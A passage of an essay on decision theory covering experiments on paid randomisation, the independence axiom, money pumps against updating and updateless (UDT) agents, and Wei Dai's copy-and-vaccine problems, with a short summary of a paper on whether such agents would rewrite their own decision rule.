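Across the experiment, 29 per cent of the students bought the coin flip at least once, mainly when neither lottery was clearly better. One such question offered a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and another that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. On these hard questions, 24 per cent bought the flip at least once, compared with 8 per cent on questions with a clearly better lottery. Only 4 per cent bought it on questions where one lottery was better whatever the student's attitude to risk. One of those questions offered a choice between 98 and 103 tokens, both certain. Buying the flip there is as poor a choice as taking the third box is for someone who prefers apples.

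Later the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that each would be repeated. Of the 80, 71 per cent changed their answer at least once. Since only one answer could count, giving different answers was a free way to randomise. In a questionnaire, most of those who switched said they did so on purpose. One wrote that some options "were not clearly better, would give each a try".

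In *Flipping a Coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) used prizes closer to an apple and an orange. Participants could win a 19-euro voucher for Amazon or Starbucks. One group could take either voucher for certain or choose a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of one and a 40 per cent chance of the other. Lotteries cost nothing, and 53 per cent of the group chose one. A second group could produce the same odds only by giving different answers to two questions, and 28 per cent did so.

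Because the lotteries were free, some of these participants may have been indifferent. Dwenger and colleagues tested this in another experiment, where the prizes were a mixed package of vouchers and a Starbucks voucher. When participants chose once, 81 per cent took the package. When others chose twice, with the second answer less likely to count, 64 per cent took it the second time. They tended to choose the less popular prize in the answer that was less likely to count, which choosing at random out of indifference wouldn't explain.

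Dwenger and colleagues also studied applications to German universities. The admissions system asked applicants for several rankings, any of which might decide where they went, and 14 per cent gave rankings that contradicted each other without a strategic reason. The researchers estimate that at least a fifth of this group ended up at a university they liked less than the one they would otherwise have attended. That is a much bigger loss than a penny, but the system was complicated and some applicants may have misunderstood it.

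People seem less keen to randomise when only their own goods are at stake. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2022), a survey of this research, describes an experiment by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher in which participants could keep €7.50, take €5 and give another person €5, or let a coin decide between the two. About a third chose the coin. When the options were money and a mug, both for the participant, only 6 per cent did. The choice facing Machina's mother, who has two children to treat fairly, is more like the first of these, but the fruit problem is more like the second, since nobody else gets the fruit you leave.

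Later work has repeated the basic finding but explains it differently. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) put repeated questions to 109 students in Rome, using a new set of lotteries, but did not offer a coin flip for sale. When the repeated questions came in a row, students departed from their first answer 27.1 per cent of the time on hard questions and 20.4 per cent on easy ones. In the Los Angeles experiment, people hardly ever switched on easy questions. Manghi and colleagues think the students in Rome were occasionally trying the lottery with the better chance of the top prize.

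Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether people like the mixtures they make. In an online experiment, 900 people set the probability of receiving each of two lotteries. They then divided the probability again, between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had just made. Someone who had chosen a 70–30 mixture because it was the best option should put all the probability on that mixture. Someone who leaned towards the first lottery but wavered should put most of the probability on the first lottery again. Of the mixtures that gave both lotteries some chance, 75 to 80 per cent fitted the pattern for wavering. Fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted a preference for the mixture.

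This weakens the case that people who switch want to randomise, but it explains the paid coin flip less well. As Agranov and Ortoleva point out, someone whose tastes fluctuate but who maximises expected utility at each moment would never buy the flip, because one of the lotteries is always at least as good as the flip. A person might still buy it by mistake.

### Hedging, indecision and blame

Of the students who said they had switched deliberately, about 70 per cent gave reasons to do with hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. To explain hedging, Agranov and Ortoleva use a model in which a person has several utility functions and judges each option by the least favourable one. On this model, a person who can't decide whether an apple is worth 10 and an orange 8, or the reverse, has a reason to want the coin, because either free fruit is worth 8 to them at worst, while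 the third button is worth 8.99 if the coin is fair. The alternatives to expected utility that ruled out the third button earlier gave each fruit a single value, so they didn't allow for this kind of doubt.

Like the fruit agent, this hedger violates independence, but for a different reason. The hedger cares about the orange under tails because the coin may have landed tails, in which case they will eat it. Once they know the coin landed heads, they stop caring about the orange, but the fruit agent doesn't.

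The hedger and the UDT1 fruit agent also respond differently to a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000, the third button almost always gives an apple, so it is almost no hedge. Its worst score is 0.999 × 8 + 0.001 × 10 − 0.01 = 7.992, so the hedger takes a free fruit instead. The UDT1 fruit agent still scores the button at 9.99. Agranov and Ortoleva's coin was always fair, so we can't tell from their students' purchases which of the two motives was at work. A hedger would also do better to flip their own penny and use the result to choose between the free fruits.

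Indecision can persist even when one option becomes much better. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, varied one option and kept the other fixed, and most subjects randomised in most of the questions. In one case the fixed option was an even chance of $20 or nothing, and the alternative was a certain sum. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's survey, subjects on average wanted to randomise for every sum from about $5 to about $12. They can't have been exactly indifferent throughout, because $12 is better than $5. If you are this unsure about apples and oranges, you might want a coin to decide, but any coin would do.

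Dwenger and colleagues suggest that people may also want to avoid responsibility for a bad choice. In their theory, you are responsible in any state where another available option would have been better however the coin landed. If you choose an apple and it turns out to be sour, you are responsible, because the orange would have been better. If a free coin flip gave you the apple, you are not responsible, because choosing the orange would have been no better had the coin landed the other way.

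This motive depends on not knowing how good the fruits will be. If you know that you prefer apples, taking one leaves you nothing to regret. The motive also fails when the flip costs a penny. Even if the coin picks the better fruit, you would have done better to choose that fruit directly and keep the penny. Taken literally, the theory therefore makes you responsible however the fruits and the coin turn out. It can explain why people accept a free lottery, but it doesn't give them a reason to pay for Dai's.

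### What the experiments can show

The experiments bear on Dai's assumption that human preferences at least approximately satisfy independence. Dai asked why they do, and the commenter SilasBarta replied that they don't. The Los Angeles results suggest that both were partly right. Students chose fairly consistently when one lottery was clearly better, but many switched or paid for a coin flip when neither was clearly better. If Adeney is right, much of that switching is noise around ordinary preferences.

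None of this shows that anyone has the fruit agent's preference. A student who pays a token might be hedging, avoiding a decision, making a mistake, or wanting heads and tails to lead to different outcomes. Research assistants sorted the students' written explanations for switching using a list of reasons that included hedging and delegation but nothing about what happens in other possible worlds.

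Even if many people did have that preference, that wouldn't make it rational. A quarter of the same students made choices of the kind Allais described, and people who think those choices are mistaken won't change their minds because of that number. If nobody ever paid for the third box, that wouldn't refute Dai either, since he claimed only that an agent using UDT1 could choose it.

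## Whether such an agent can be exploited

Decision theorists often defend independence by arguing that a trader could take money from anyone who violates it. The simplest trick of this kind works on people with circular preferences. Suppose you prefer an orange to an apple, a pear to an orange and an apple to a pear, and would pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can start you off with an apple, then swap it for the orange, the orange for the pear, and the pear for the apple, charging a penny each time. You end up with the apple you started with and three pennies fewer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

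Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that violating independence would also turn us into money pumps. Dai disagreed in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* because he thought a money pump requires circular preferences, and preferences can violate independence without being circular. In his view, this is why the axioms list transitivity and independence separately. Yudkowsky's argument seemed to him to cover only agents that violate independence but "try to use expected utility maximization anyway", and it would be no surprise if those agents behaved inconsistently.

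The fruit agent's preferences aren't circular, because its utility function U assigns each vector a single number that accounts for any lost pennies. If the agent accepts only trades that raise this number, no series of trades can return it to its original vector with fewer pennies, since that would have a lower number. This proof assumes that the agent uses the same U for every trade, but if it updates on the coin between trades, it may start to value the fruit differently.

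### Paying twice for an apple

Suppose the agent slightly prefers apples to oranges when it gets the same fruit in both worlds. It scores two apples at 6, two oranges at 5 and any mixed pair at 10. As before, the total drops by 0.005 for each world in which the agent loses a penny.

The agent pays a penny for the third option and receives an orange, so it learns that the coin landed tails. Before it eats the orange, a trader offers it an apple in exchange for the orange and another penny. If the agent updates, it discards the heads world and has to compare the two fruits on their own. Its preferences over vectors don't determine how to do that, but it might naturally fall back on its ranking of the sure fruits, in which apples come first, and so pay for the swap.

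| Plan | Heads (P1) | Tails (P2) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the free apple | apple | apple | 6 |
| Pay for the third option and keep the fruit | apple, less a penny | orange, less a penny | 9.99 |
| Pay for the third option and swap any orange | apple, less a penny | apple, less two pennies | 5.985 |

The updating agent follows the last plan, which is the worst of the three. It gets an apple whichever way the coin landed and pays one or two pennies for it, although it could have had one for free.

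In a money pump, as usually defined, an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Elliott Thornley gives this definition in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post of March 2026. It excludes cases where the agent loses money because it didn't know what was coming, which can happen to anyone. So we should tell the agent about the swap at the start. If it still pays the first penny because it wants different fruit in the two worlds, and the second because it now just wants an apple, the case meets the definition.

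### Why an updateless agent keeps the orange

A UDT1 agent treats the trader's offer as a new input to its algorithm S. The input describes an agent that has paid for the third option, is holding an orange, and can have an apple for another penny. Only P2 calls S with this input, because in P1 the agent already has an apple and no trader approaches it.

The agent then compares the outcomes of each answer. If S refuses the swap, P1 ends with an apple less a penny and P2 ends with an orange less a penny, so the vector scores 9.99. If S accepts, P1 ends as before, but P2 ends with an apple less two pennies. That vector scores 5.985, so the agent keeps the orange. The trader would have to offer it more than 800 pennies to take the apple.

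The agent knows that it isn't in P1, but an orange in P2 is still worth having because of the apple in P1. An updating agent stops taking that apple into account when it chooses in P2.

This is the best support UDT gives Dai's claim. An agent that never discards possible worlds can act consistently on preferences that span them, whereas an agent with the same preferences that discards worlds as it learns would undo its own purchases.

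### Hammond, McClennen and Machina

The economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument for independence in 1988. As *On The Independence Axiom* explains it, he showed that independence follows from two conditions on choices made over time. The first, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to carry out whatever plan it made before the uncertainty was resolved. The second, consequentialism, requires its choice at each point to depend only on what can still happen. (The ethical theory of the same name is a different matter.)

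To see why, suppose an agent satisfies both conditions and has to choose between an apple and an orange after learning that the coin landed heads. Consequentialism implies that the fruit it would have had under tails makes no difference to this choice. Dynamic consistency implies that the agent planned to make the same choice before it learned about the coin. So if it preferred (apple, orange) to (orange, orange) at that stage, it must also have preferred (apple, apple) to (orange, apple), as independence requires.

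An agent that violates independence must therefore give up one of the two conditions. The agent that paid twice gave up dynamic consistency, and the UDT1 agent gives up consequentialism. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that a trader can exploit an agent only if it gives up dynamic consistency. Nobody can charge an agent for changing its mind if it always sticks to its plan, so independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding this kind of exploitation.

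Edward McClennen had developed this position in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. His "resolute chooser" evaluates the whole decision tree in advance, selects the best plan and carries it out without re-evaluating it along the way. Machina had also rejected consequentialism in his 1989 paper. In his example, a mother has one treat to give to either her daughter or her son, and she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing her daughter. After her daughter wins the toss, the mother won't toss again, because her son has had his chance.

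A UDT1 agent makes the same choice as McClennen's resolute chooser, but it doesn't need to have planned in advance. A resolute chooser must fix its plan at some point, and one commenter on the 2026 post objected that agents outside toy problems don't begin their lives at the start of a game. Even if a UDT1 agent first thought about the problem with the orange already in its hand, it would compare the same two vectors and refuse the swap.

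An agent that updates can also protect itself by looking ahead, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. It predicts that it would swap an orange for an apple, which would make paying for the third option worth only 5.985, so it takes the free apple, worth 6. It loses no money to traders, but it misses the plan worth 9.99, which it would have preferred and could have followed just by refusing the swap.

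The 2026 post originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that they sometimes have to settle for plans they themselves consider worse from the outset, which counts as a money pump on the usual definition, and the post's author added a correction. In the fruit problem, a sophisticated chooser would pay up to 399 pennies for the third option with a guarantee against later swaps. A UDT1 agent doesn't need the guarantee, so it can get the same pair of fruits for a penny.

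### Why honour a world you know isn't real?

Thornley thought the post had neglected the case against resolute choice, and he summarised a dilemma from Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). When the time comes to carry out the plan, the resolute chooser may prefer to do something else. If so, it acts against its own preferences by sticking to the plan, which seems irrational. If not, it must have changed its preferences to fit the plan, so its success is no defence of the preferences it started with.

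The dilemma is less of a problem for UDT1 than for someone who wants (apple, orange) beforehand but, on seeing the orange, would rather have an apple. The fruit agent has one set of preferences, over vectors, and they favour keeping the orange both before and after it learns how the coin landed, so it does not have to resist a temptation or change what it wants. The 2026 post gives a similar reply on behalf of agents that care about how their wealth grows over a whole lifetime, since those agents never had a separate preference about each step.

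Still, the reply works only if the agent cares about the heads world even after the coin has landed tails. Another commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* said that if you violate consequentialism, you pass up a choice that would satisfy your preferences better in your present circumstances. He found it odd to reject money pumps because they make you poorer than you need to be, and then to accept a rule with the same fault. Whether the fruit agent has this fault depends on whether its preferences are about its present circumstances. It gives up nothing by its own standard when it keeps the orange, but to someone who cares only about what they are going to eat, it turns down a better fruit for the sake of one that doesn't exist.

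Counterfactual mugging is easier to defend in this respect. The agent that pays Omega can say that its willingness to pay earns it $10,000 when the coin lands the other way. Refusing the swap earns nothing in the heads world, where the agent gets an apple less a penny whatever it would have done with an orange. It refuses only because it wants the two worlds to differ. Someone who thinks that all possible worlds are real, as Dai was inclined to, can at least say that the other apple exists.

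A trader can also profit from the UDT1 agent with a single offer. The agent would pay up to 399 pennies to have the coin determine its fruit, and whichever way the coin landed, it would get a fruit it could have had for free. If outcomes consist only of fruit and pennies, the trader has exploited the agent, even though the agent never changed its mind. If the contrast between worlds is also part of the outcome, the agent has bought something that none of the free options provided. We can't use the money-pump argument to choose between these descriptions, because we would first need to know what the agent has lost.

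### Two coins

In Gustafsson (2020), *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, the agent chooses only once, so it has no earlier purchase to undo. Before the choice, a fair coin determines which of two offers the agent will face. Adapted to the fruit, with Dai's coin also fair, the offers are:

| First coin | Free option | Option costing a penny |
|---|---|---|
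| Heads | orange | apple if Dai's coin landed heads, orange if tails |
| Tails | apple | orange if Dai's coin landed heads, apple if tails |

An agent that wants different fruit in Dai's two worlds will pay a penny in either case. Before the first coin lands, it has a 1/4 chance of each combination of fruit (apple or orange) and Dai's coin (heads or tails), whether it plans to pay or never to pay, so planning to pay leaves it with the same chances and a penny less in every outcome.

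Gustafsson uses four principles to conclude that such preferences are irrational. First, if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it if it is made worse by a small enough amount. Second, you never follow a plan when you could follow one you prefer, either at the start or later on. Third, if you can pair the equally likely results of two options so that one option has the better result in every pair, you prefer that option. Fourth, rational preferences never force anyone to break rules like these.

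He aimed the argument at people with the preferences Allais described and at people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. It works well against them because none of their individual choices violates the third principle. Gustafsson notes that even Buchak, who defends the preferences Allais described, accepts a stronger version of that principle.

The fruit agent violates both the third principle and statewise dominance before the first coin is involved, because the free apple is better than either result of the third option. So anyone who accepts the principle already has a reason not to press the third button, and Gustafsson's longer argument adds nothing to it. A defender of the fruit agent must reject the principle from the start, arguing that a list of fruits with their probabilities leaves out how the fruits are arranged across worlds.

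With two coins there are four possible worlds, so UDT1's recommendation depends on how the agent's preferences extend to all of them. If the agent wants different fruits on Dai's heads and Dai's tails for each result of the first coin, it pays. If it only wants both fruits to appear somewhere among the four worlds, it doesn't need to pay, because the free options already provide them.

### Facing many gambles

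Even if a single choice can reasonably violate independence, a lifetime of choices might bring an agent back to expected utility. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, argued for this in the same month that Dai described his boxes. He assumed that the agent already has a utility function, so that each gamble has a mean and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely its results spread around the mean. In place of independence he used two weaker conditions:

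- If a gamble's standard deviation is small enough compared with its positive mean, the agent values it at close to the mean.
- The agent never values a gamble with a positive mean above a certainty of getting that mean.

A bet that wins 2 or loses 1 on a fair coin has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a cautious agent might refuse it. A hundred such bets on separate coins have a combined mean of 50 and a standard deviation of only 15. The mean grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The first condition therefore requires the agent to value the whole collection at almost its mean once there are enough bets. The second implies that the agent can't do as well by turning down a substantial share of them, because that would reduce the mean. With enough independent bets of limited spread, it must accept nearly all the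 available value, much as an expected-utility maximiser would.

This doesn't make the fruit agent conform, because the agent violates the second condition. The original version of the agent values two apples and two oranges equally at 6. Judged fruit by fruit, the third option has a mean of 6 and no spread before subtracting the penny, yet the agent values it at 10. Repetition wouldn't help either. If the agent faced a hundred such choices with a hundred coins, and valued the contrast separately each time, it would pay a hundred pennies.

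Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about whether hypothetical losses matter. One cited Yudkowsky's two-stage version of Allais's problem, in which someone with the usual preferences loses a cent or two compared with someone who is consistent. SilasBarta replied that saying he preferred B to A didn't oblige him to exchange one for the other on demand, and that Allais's subjects had never faced such exchanges. His opponent answered that experimenters had pumped money out of gamblers in Las Vegas, citing Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Those gamblers had circular preferences, since they preferred one bet but put a higher price on another, so the example also supports Dai's view of money pumps.

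SilasBarta's point applies to the fruit, since nobody in Dai's story offers an apple to swap. But the two-stage case tests whether the agent's preferences are coherent, and the agent can fail it without meeting a trader. Gustafsson's fourth principle makes this explicit by covering every possible situation.

### The discussion in 2026

*On The Independence Axiom* calls for abandoning expected utility theory. It argues that Armstrong's result holds only when gains and losses are additive, and fails when they multiply. Suppose you repeatedly stake all your money on a fair coin that raises it by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. The average gain is 5 per cent a round, but one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had. Someone who keeps playing will almost certainly go broke. The post recommends ergodicity economics, the physicist Ole Peters's approach, which evaluates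 a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time along a single path.

Several readers doubted that this requires violating independence, since an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility over wealth would turn down the same bet. The author replied that the two approaches differ when gains and losses are added to wealth rather than multiplying it, because ergodicity economics then uses a linear function instead of a logarithm. He argued that no single utility function over final wealth can reproduce this, because the function changes with the process. The commenters didn't resolve the disagreement, but it has little relevance to the fruit agent, which doesn't want its wealth to grow faster.

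The post also quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, another LessWrong contributor. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that when you observe something, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". He thought the case for expected utility fails without that assumption. The post goes further and treats updating and independence as formally the same thing. One reader objected that UDT still obeys independence when it chooses a policy, and has a numerical utility function, though over different things.

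The objection holds for many updateless agents, including the one that pays Omega. Garrabrant's observation is better understood as removing a reason for the independence axiom. If an agent is allowed to still care about worlds it has ruled out, Hammond's proof no longer applies to it, and its preferences may or may not be separable.

Dai joined the discussion on 15 March 2026 and said that UDT came partly from asking what decision theory would look like without independence. In 2009 he had argued that uncertainty about one's own place in the world doesn't satisfy independence, and Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that the problem extends to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai wrote up UDT two months later with that discussion in mind. He didn't revive his claim about the fruit, or say that rational preferences must violate independence.

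Dai did add that, as far as he knew, how to handle uncertainty about mathematics was still an open problem, the one for which *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses a placeholder. UDT1 refuses the π button because it averages over the unknown digit. If Dai doesn't regard that averaging as a settled part of his theory, he isn't committed to calling the purchase a mistake.

Steven Byrnes asked in the same thread whether, in a free market, AI agents that follow independence would gradually gain more resources than those that don't. Others replied that the answer depends on how we add up resources across the ways the market might go. At least in Dai's problem, the method of adding doesn't matter for the fruit agent, because an agent that takes the free apple ends up a penny richer than the fruit agent in both worlds.

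### Whether the agent would change its own rule

An agent that expects to act against its present wishes has a reason to alter itself if it can, as the sophisticated chooser does when it pays for a guarantee against swaps. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, studied when updateless agents have no such reason. They wanted to know whether an AI system's safety properties would survive if it could edit its own code.

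Their first result concerns UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how the agent produces it. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the two-stage case, an agent that refused the swap would score 9.99 whether or not it had rewired itself to refuse.

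Demski and colleagues define value as expected utility under a fixed prior, which doesn't cover the fruit agent. But their proof needs only the premise that policies with the same behaviour have the same value, so it also works for a U that isn't separable. The proof gives the fruit agent no advantage over an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that likes apples, though. That maximiser takes the free apple, never sees the swap and has no reason to change its rule either.

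Because UDT1 chooses one response at a time, it can miss the best combination of responses. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it pressed green the other time, UDT1 presses red, although pressing green twice would pay more.

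The paper's proof that UDT1 won't want to modify itself has to assume that the agent never falls into such traps. Under this assumption, whenever another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good to the agent as the action it would actually take. The paper calls this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and presents its results as sketches for others to develop.

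The two-stage fruit problem contains a mild trap of this sort. When a UDT1 agent decides whether to pay the first penny, it has to estimate what it would do with an orange later. If q is the probability that it would refuse the swap, paying is worth

9.99q + 5.985(1 − q),

which is more than 6 as long as q is above about 0.004. An agent that was certain it would swap would take the free apple instead. It would then never hold the orange, so neither answer to the trader would affect its score, and UDT1 would give it no reason to prefer refusing. UDT1.1 avoids the trap by evaluating both decisions together. It pays the first penny and keeps the orange.

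## When the person choosing has been copied

Dai had used three buttons in an earlier problem, about someone who has been copied and can't tell which of the two is the original. He described it in his June 2009 post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, where he questioned whether independence, and with it expected utility theory, applies to this kind of uncertainty.

Someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want to make sure at least one of you gets an effective vaccine.

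Dai didn't specify how likely the vaccines are to work. Suppose that exactly one of them works, and that it is equally likely to be either. Since the rooms are identical and the two of you think alike, suppose too that you both press the same button:

| | Vaccine A works | Vaccine B works | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both press A | success | failure | 1/2 |
| Both press B | failure | success | 1/2 |
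| Both press C | success | success | 1 |

Dai's answer is that you press C. This choice resembles the third button in the fruit problem, with vaccines in place of fruit, and the original and the clone in place of heads and tails. The difference is that both vaccines go to real people in the same world, so you have an ordinary reason to want the vaccines to differ. If the states are the two possible facts about which vaccine works, C even dominates A and B statewise.

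### Why independence seems to fail

Dai accepts independence in ordinary cases because only one possible world is actual. That reason doesn't apply to copies in the same world, because they can affect each other and you can care about the combination of their situations.

In each pair of vaccines, the original's comes first and the clone's second. You prefer (A, B) to (B, B), because a mixed pair is certain to include the vaccine that works. If independence applied to the pairs, you would also have to prefer (A, A) to (B, A), but you prefer (B, A). Dai gave this argument when a reader asked him what problem his example illustrated.

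He saw a dilemma in how to describe the consequences of pressing a button. If we describe them locally, the consequence of pressing A is "I get vaccine A". This has no fixed utility, because it is valuable if your counterpart got vaccine B and adds nothing if your counterpart already has A. If we describe them globally, the consequence of pressing A is "we both get vaccine A". This is the same whether you are the original or the clone, so the probability that you are the original does not affect the decision.

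A commenter explained the difference by counting. Two people with three buttons each can press them in nine combinations. You can express any preference about these combinations if you value each one separately, but you can't express a preference for the vaccines to differ if you assign values to six separate events, three for each person, and add them up. Preferences about the two people are non-separable, just as the fruit agent's preferences about heads and tails are.

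Expected utility theory can handle the global description. It assigns utility 1 to success and 0 to failure in each possible world, and C scores 1. UDT1 does the same calculation. Both copies run S on the same input, so S returns the same button to both, and the only worlds to compare are the one where A works and the one where B works. The preferences are separable across those worlds, so choosing C doesn't violate independence in the sense relevant to the fruit example.

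### The room-number game

Dai added the buttons after a reader complained that the post had no meaningful example. The commenter cousin_it then restated the problem without any copying. You are in a room with buttons labelled "1", "2" and "my room number", and another test subject is in a second room with the same buttons. You know that the rooms have different numbers but not which number is yours. You each get $100 if the buttons you press correspond to different numbers, and nothing otherwise.

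You get nothing if you both press "1" or both press "2", but you each get $100 if you both press "my room number". The answer is obvious, and cousin_it asked what was supposed to be interesting about the problem.

Dai replied that the paradox had disappeared because game theory already accounts for how the players' choices interact. He had been criticising a different method, in which you assign a probability to being in each place and then maximise expected utility, treating your location like any other uncertain fact. The solution to the room-number game never uses the probability of being in room 1, and he asked whether such probabilities mean anything.

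One person replied that they do, but that they cancel out in this game, and cited evolutionary game theory, where the probability of being in a given position corresponds to how common a type of organism is. Dai asked how that would solve the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think 1/3.

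The answer Dai got was that Sleeping Beauty's wakings don't interact, so she can maximise expected utility without difficulty once someone specifies the rewards. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If every ticket counts, always buying gets her one losing ticket on heads and two winning tickets on tails, so she breaks even at a price of about 67 cents. If only one ticket counts however often she wakes, she breaks even at 50 cents. She can work out both prices without deciding whether halfers or thirders are right. This supports Dai's suspicion that it isn't clear what people disagree about when they argue over such probabilities, at least until someone connects the probabilities to decisions.

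Another commenter thought the whole problem came from an incomplete description. He argued that if each copy's world state includes which copy it is, the existing theory works, and each copy can treat the other like any other agent. A critic replied that this avoids the question, because someone could give an uploaded mind perfect amnesia and leave it unable to tell which copy it is. The critic is right that this uncertainty can exist, but treating the other copy as a separate agent is still a useful way to test the choice of C.

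### If the other copy's choice is fixed

So far, both copies have pressed the same button. Suppose instead that you regard your counterpart's choice as a fact you can't affect, and that you think you are equally likely to be the original or the clone. Your chance of success then depends on both choices:

| | Other presses A | Other presses B | Other presses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You press A | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
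| You press B | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| You press C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The entries of 3/4 arise because you don't know whether you are the original or the clone. Suppose you press A and your counterpart presses C. If you are the original, the two of you get different vaccines, and the chance of success is 1. If you are the clone, you both get the same vaccine, and the chance is 1/2. So the probability of being the original matters here, contrary to the second half of Dai's dilemma.

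If you expect your counterpart to press C, you should press C too. But if you expect them to toss a fair coin between A and B, each of your three buttons has a 3/4 chance of success, so tossing a coin yourself is as good as any other choice. Game theorists call it an equilibrium when both copies toss coins, because neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. This equilibrium is worth 0.75, compared with 1 when both copies press C.

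The bad equilibrium is fragile because any chance that the other copy presses C makes pressing C better than tossing a coin between A and B. If that chance is c, pressing C scores 0.75 + 0.25c, while the coin always scores 0.75. Pressing A beats C only if the other copy is more likely than not to press B, and pressing B beats C only if it is more likely than not to press A, but identical copies have no obvious reason to expect either.

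### Dai's second thoughts

The two ways of treating your counterpart correspond to the two main theories of how an act relates to its consequences. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you consider only what your act brings about, so you hold your counterpart's choice fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you also treat your act as evidence about everything else. Your pressing C is strong evidence that your copy presses C too.

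In March 2024 a reader told Dai that he couldn't see how preferring C violates independence. He compared the problem to a version of the mother's coin toss with a car instead of the treat. He noted that tossing the coin isn't quite the same as a half-and-half mixture of the other two options, and that pressing C isn't a mixture of pressing A and pressing B.

Dai thought this made sense, at least under EDT. When you press C, you expect that either you get A and your counterpart gets B, or the reverse. That is not a gamble between "we both get A" and "we both get B", so preferring C doesn't violate independence. He guessed that in 2009 he had been assuming CDT uncritically because he thought it was the mainstream academic theory. Under CDT, he reasoned, pressing C gives you an even chance of each vaccine, so strictly preferring it to both A and B would violate independence. You could add "C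 was pressed" to the consequences and value that, but he considered this too much of a hack. He concluded that the vaccine example is more of an argument against CDT than against independence.

The reader suspected that even under CDT, pressing C should make the two of you more likely to get different vaccines, because your counterpart might also press it. Both of them found this confusing. The table shows that the reader was right. Compared with choosing at random between A and B, pressing C raises the chance of success by a quarter of the probability that the other copy presses C.

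Dai's revised conclusion is therefore a little too harsh on CDT. His calculation includes only the vaccine that you get, but someone who follows CDT can care about both people's vaccines and so choose C without violating independence. But if two copies each expect the other to toss a coin, CDT doesn't require either to stop tossing one.

### What if each copy wants to save itself?

The case for C also depends on the copies sharing a goal. Suppose vaccine A has a 0.6 chance of being the one that works, and each copy cares only about whether its own vaccine works:

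| | Shared goal, both press the same button | Selfish goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 |

A copy that cares only about itself should press A. It is like the person who prefers apples to oranges, because C just mixes the better option with a worse one. The probability of being the original, r, now matters too, because C is worth 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) to this copy.

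Dai has come to see preferences like this as a difficulty for his own theory. In a comment of 6 March 2024, he said that he had removed all indexicals (terms such as "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where) from UDT because he found them too hard to think about. A UDT agent identifies itself by its source code, which is the same for both copies, so its utility function can value what happens to the original and to the clone but not what happens to "me". Dai thought this a great advantage until he noticed that people plausibly do have indexical values, which may not translate easily into his framework. People also cannot read their own source code, which makes UDT hard or impossible for them to use. He referred readers to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* for more on these problems.

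### When one press changes what the next can do

When Dai reconsidered his 2009 argument, he still tentatively believed that another part of it held up. That part covers physical interaction, where one copy's action changes what the other's button will do. An early reader of the post had constructed an example that used memory loss instead of copying.

You enter a room with two buttons. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time you press it. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only if it hasn't already paid out. After you press a button, someone erases your memory and sends you back in, and you can't tell the second visit from the first. Unless you can randomise, you will press the same button both times.

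Pressing X twice is worth 2p × $100. Pressing Y twice is worth $150 times the chance of at least one success, which is 2p − p². Y is better when p is 0.5 ($112.50 against $100), X is better when p is 0.9 ($180 against $148.50), and the two are equally good when p is 2/3.

Independence doesn't require you to prefer Y, even though $150 is better than $100, because the buttons don't offer the same chance of winning, as the reader who devised the example pointed out. Both appear to pay with probability p, but a press of Y can also fail because an earlier press has already won the money. If you count the two visits as equally likely, a press of Y pays with probability p(1 − p/2). Because the presses interact physically, you can't list the consequences of one without considering the other, but expected utility theory gives the right answer when applied to the total.

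The same reader considered two people who share their winnings and can plan in advance. One can then press X while the other presses Y, which is worth $250p in total. If p is more than 1/3, this is better than both pressing Y. When p is 0.5, it is worth $125, compared with $112.50 if both press Y. A person with no memory of the first visit can't arrange this without some clue to which visit it is.

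### Copies with numbers

In February 2010 Dai described a thought experiment that exposed a fault in UDT1. Omega copies you and gives each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or option B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

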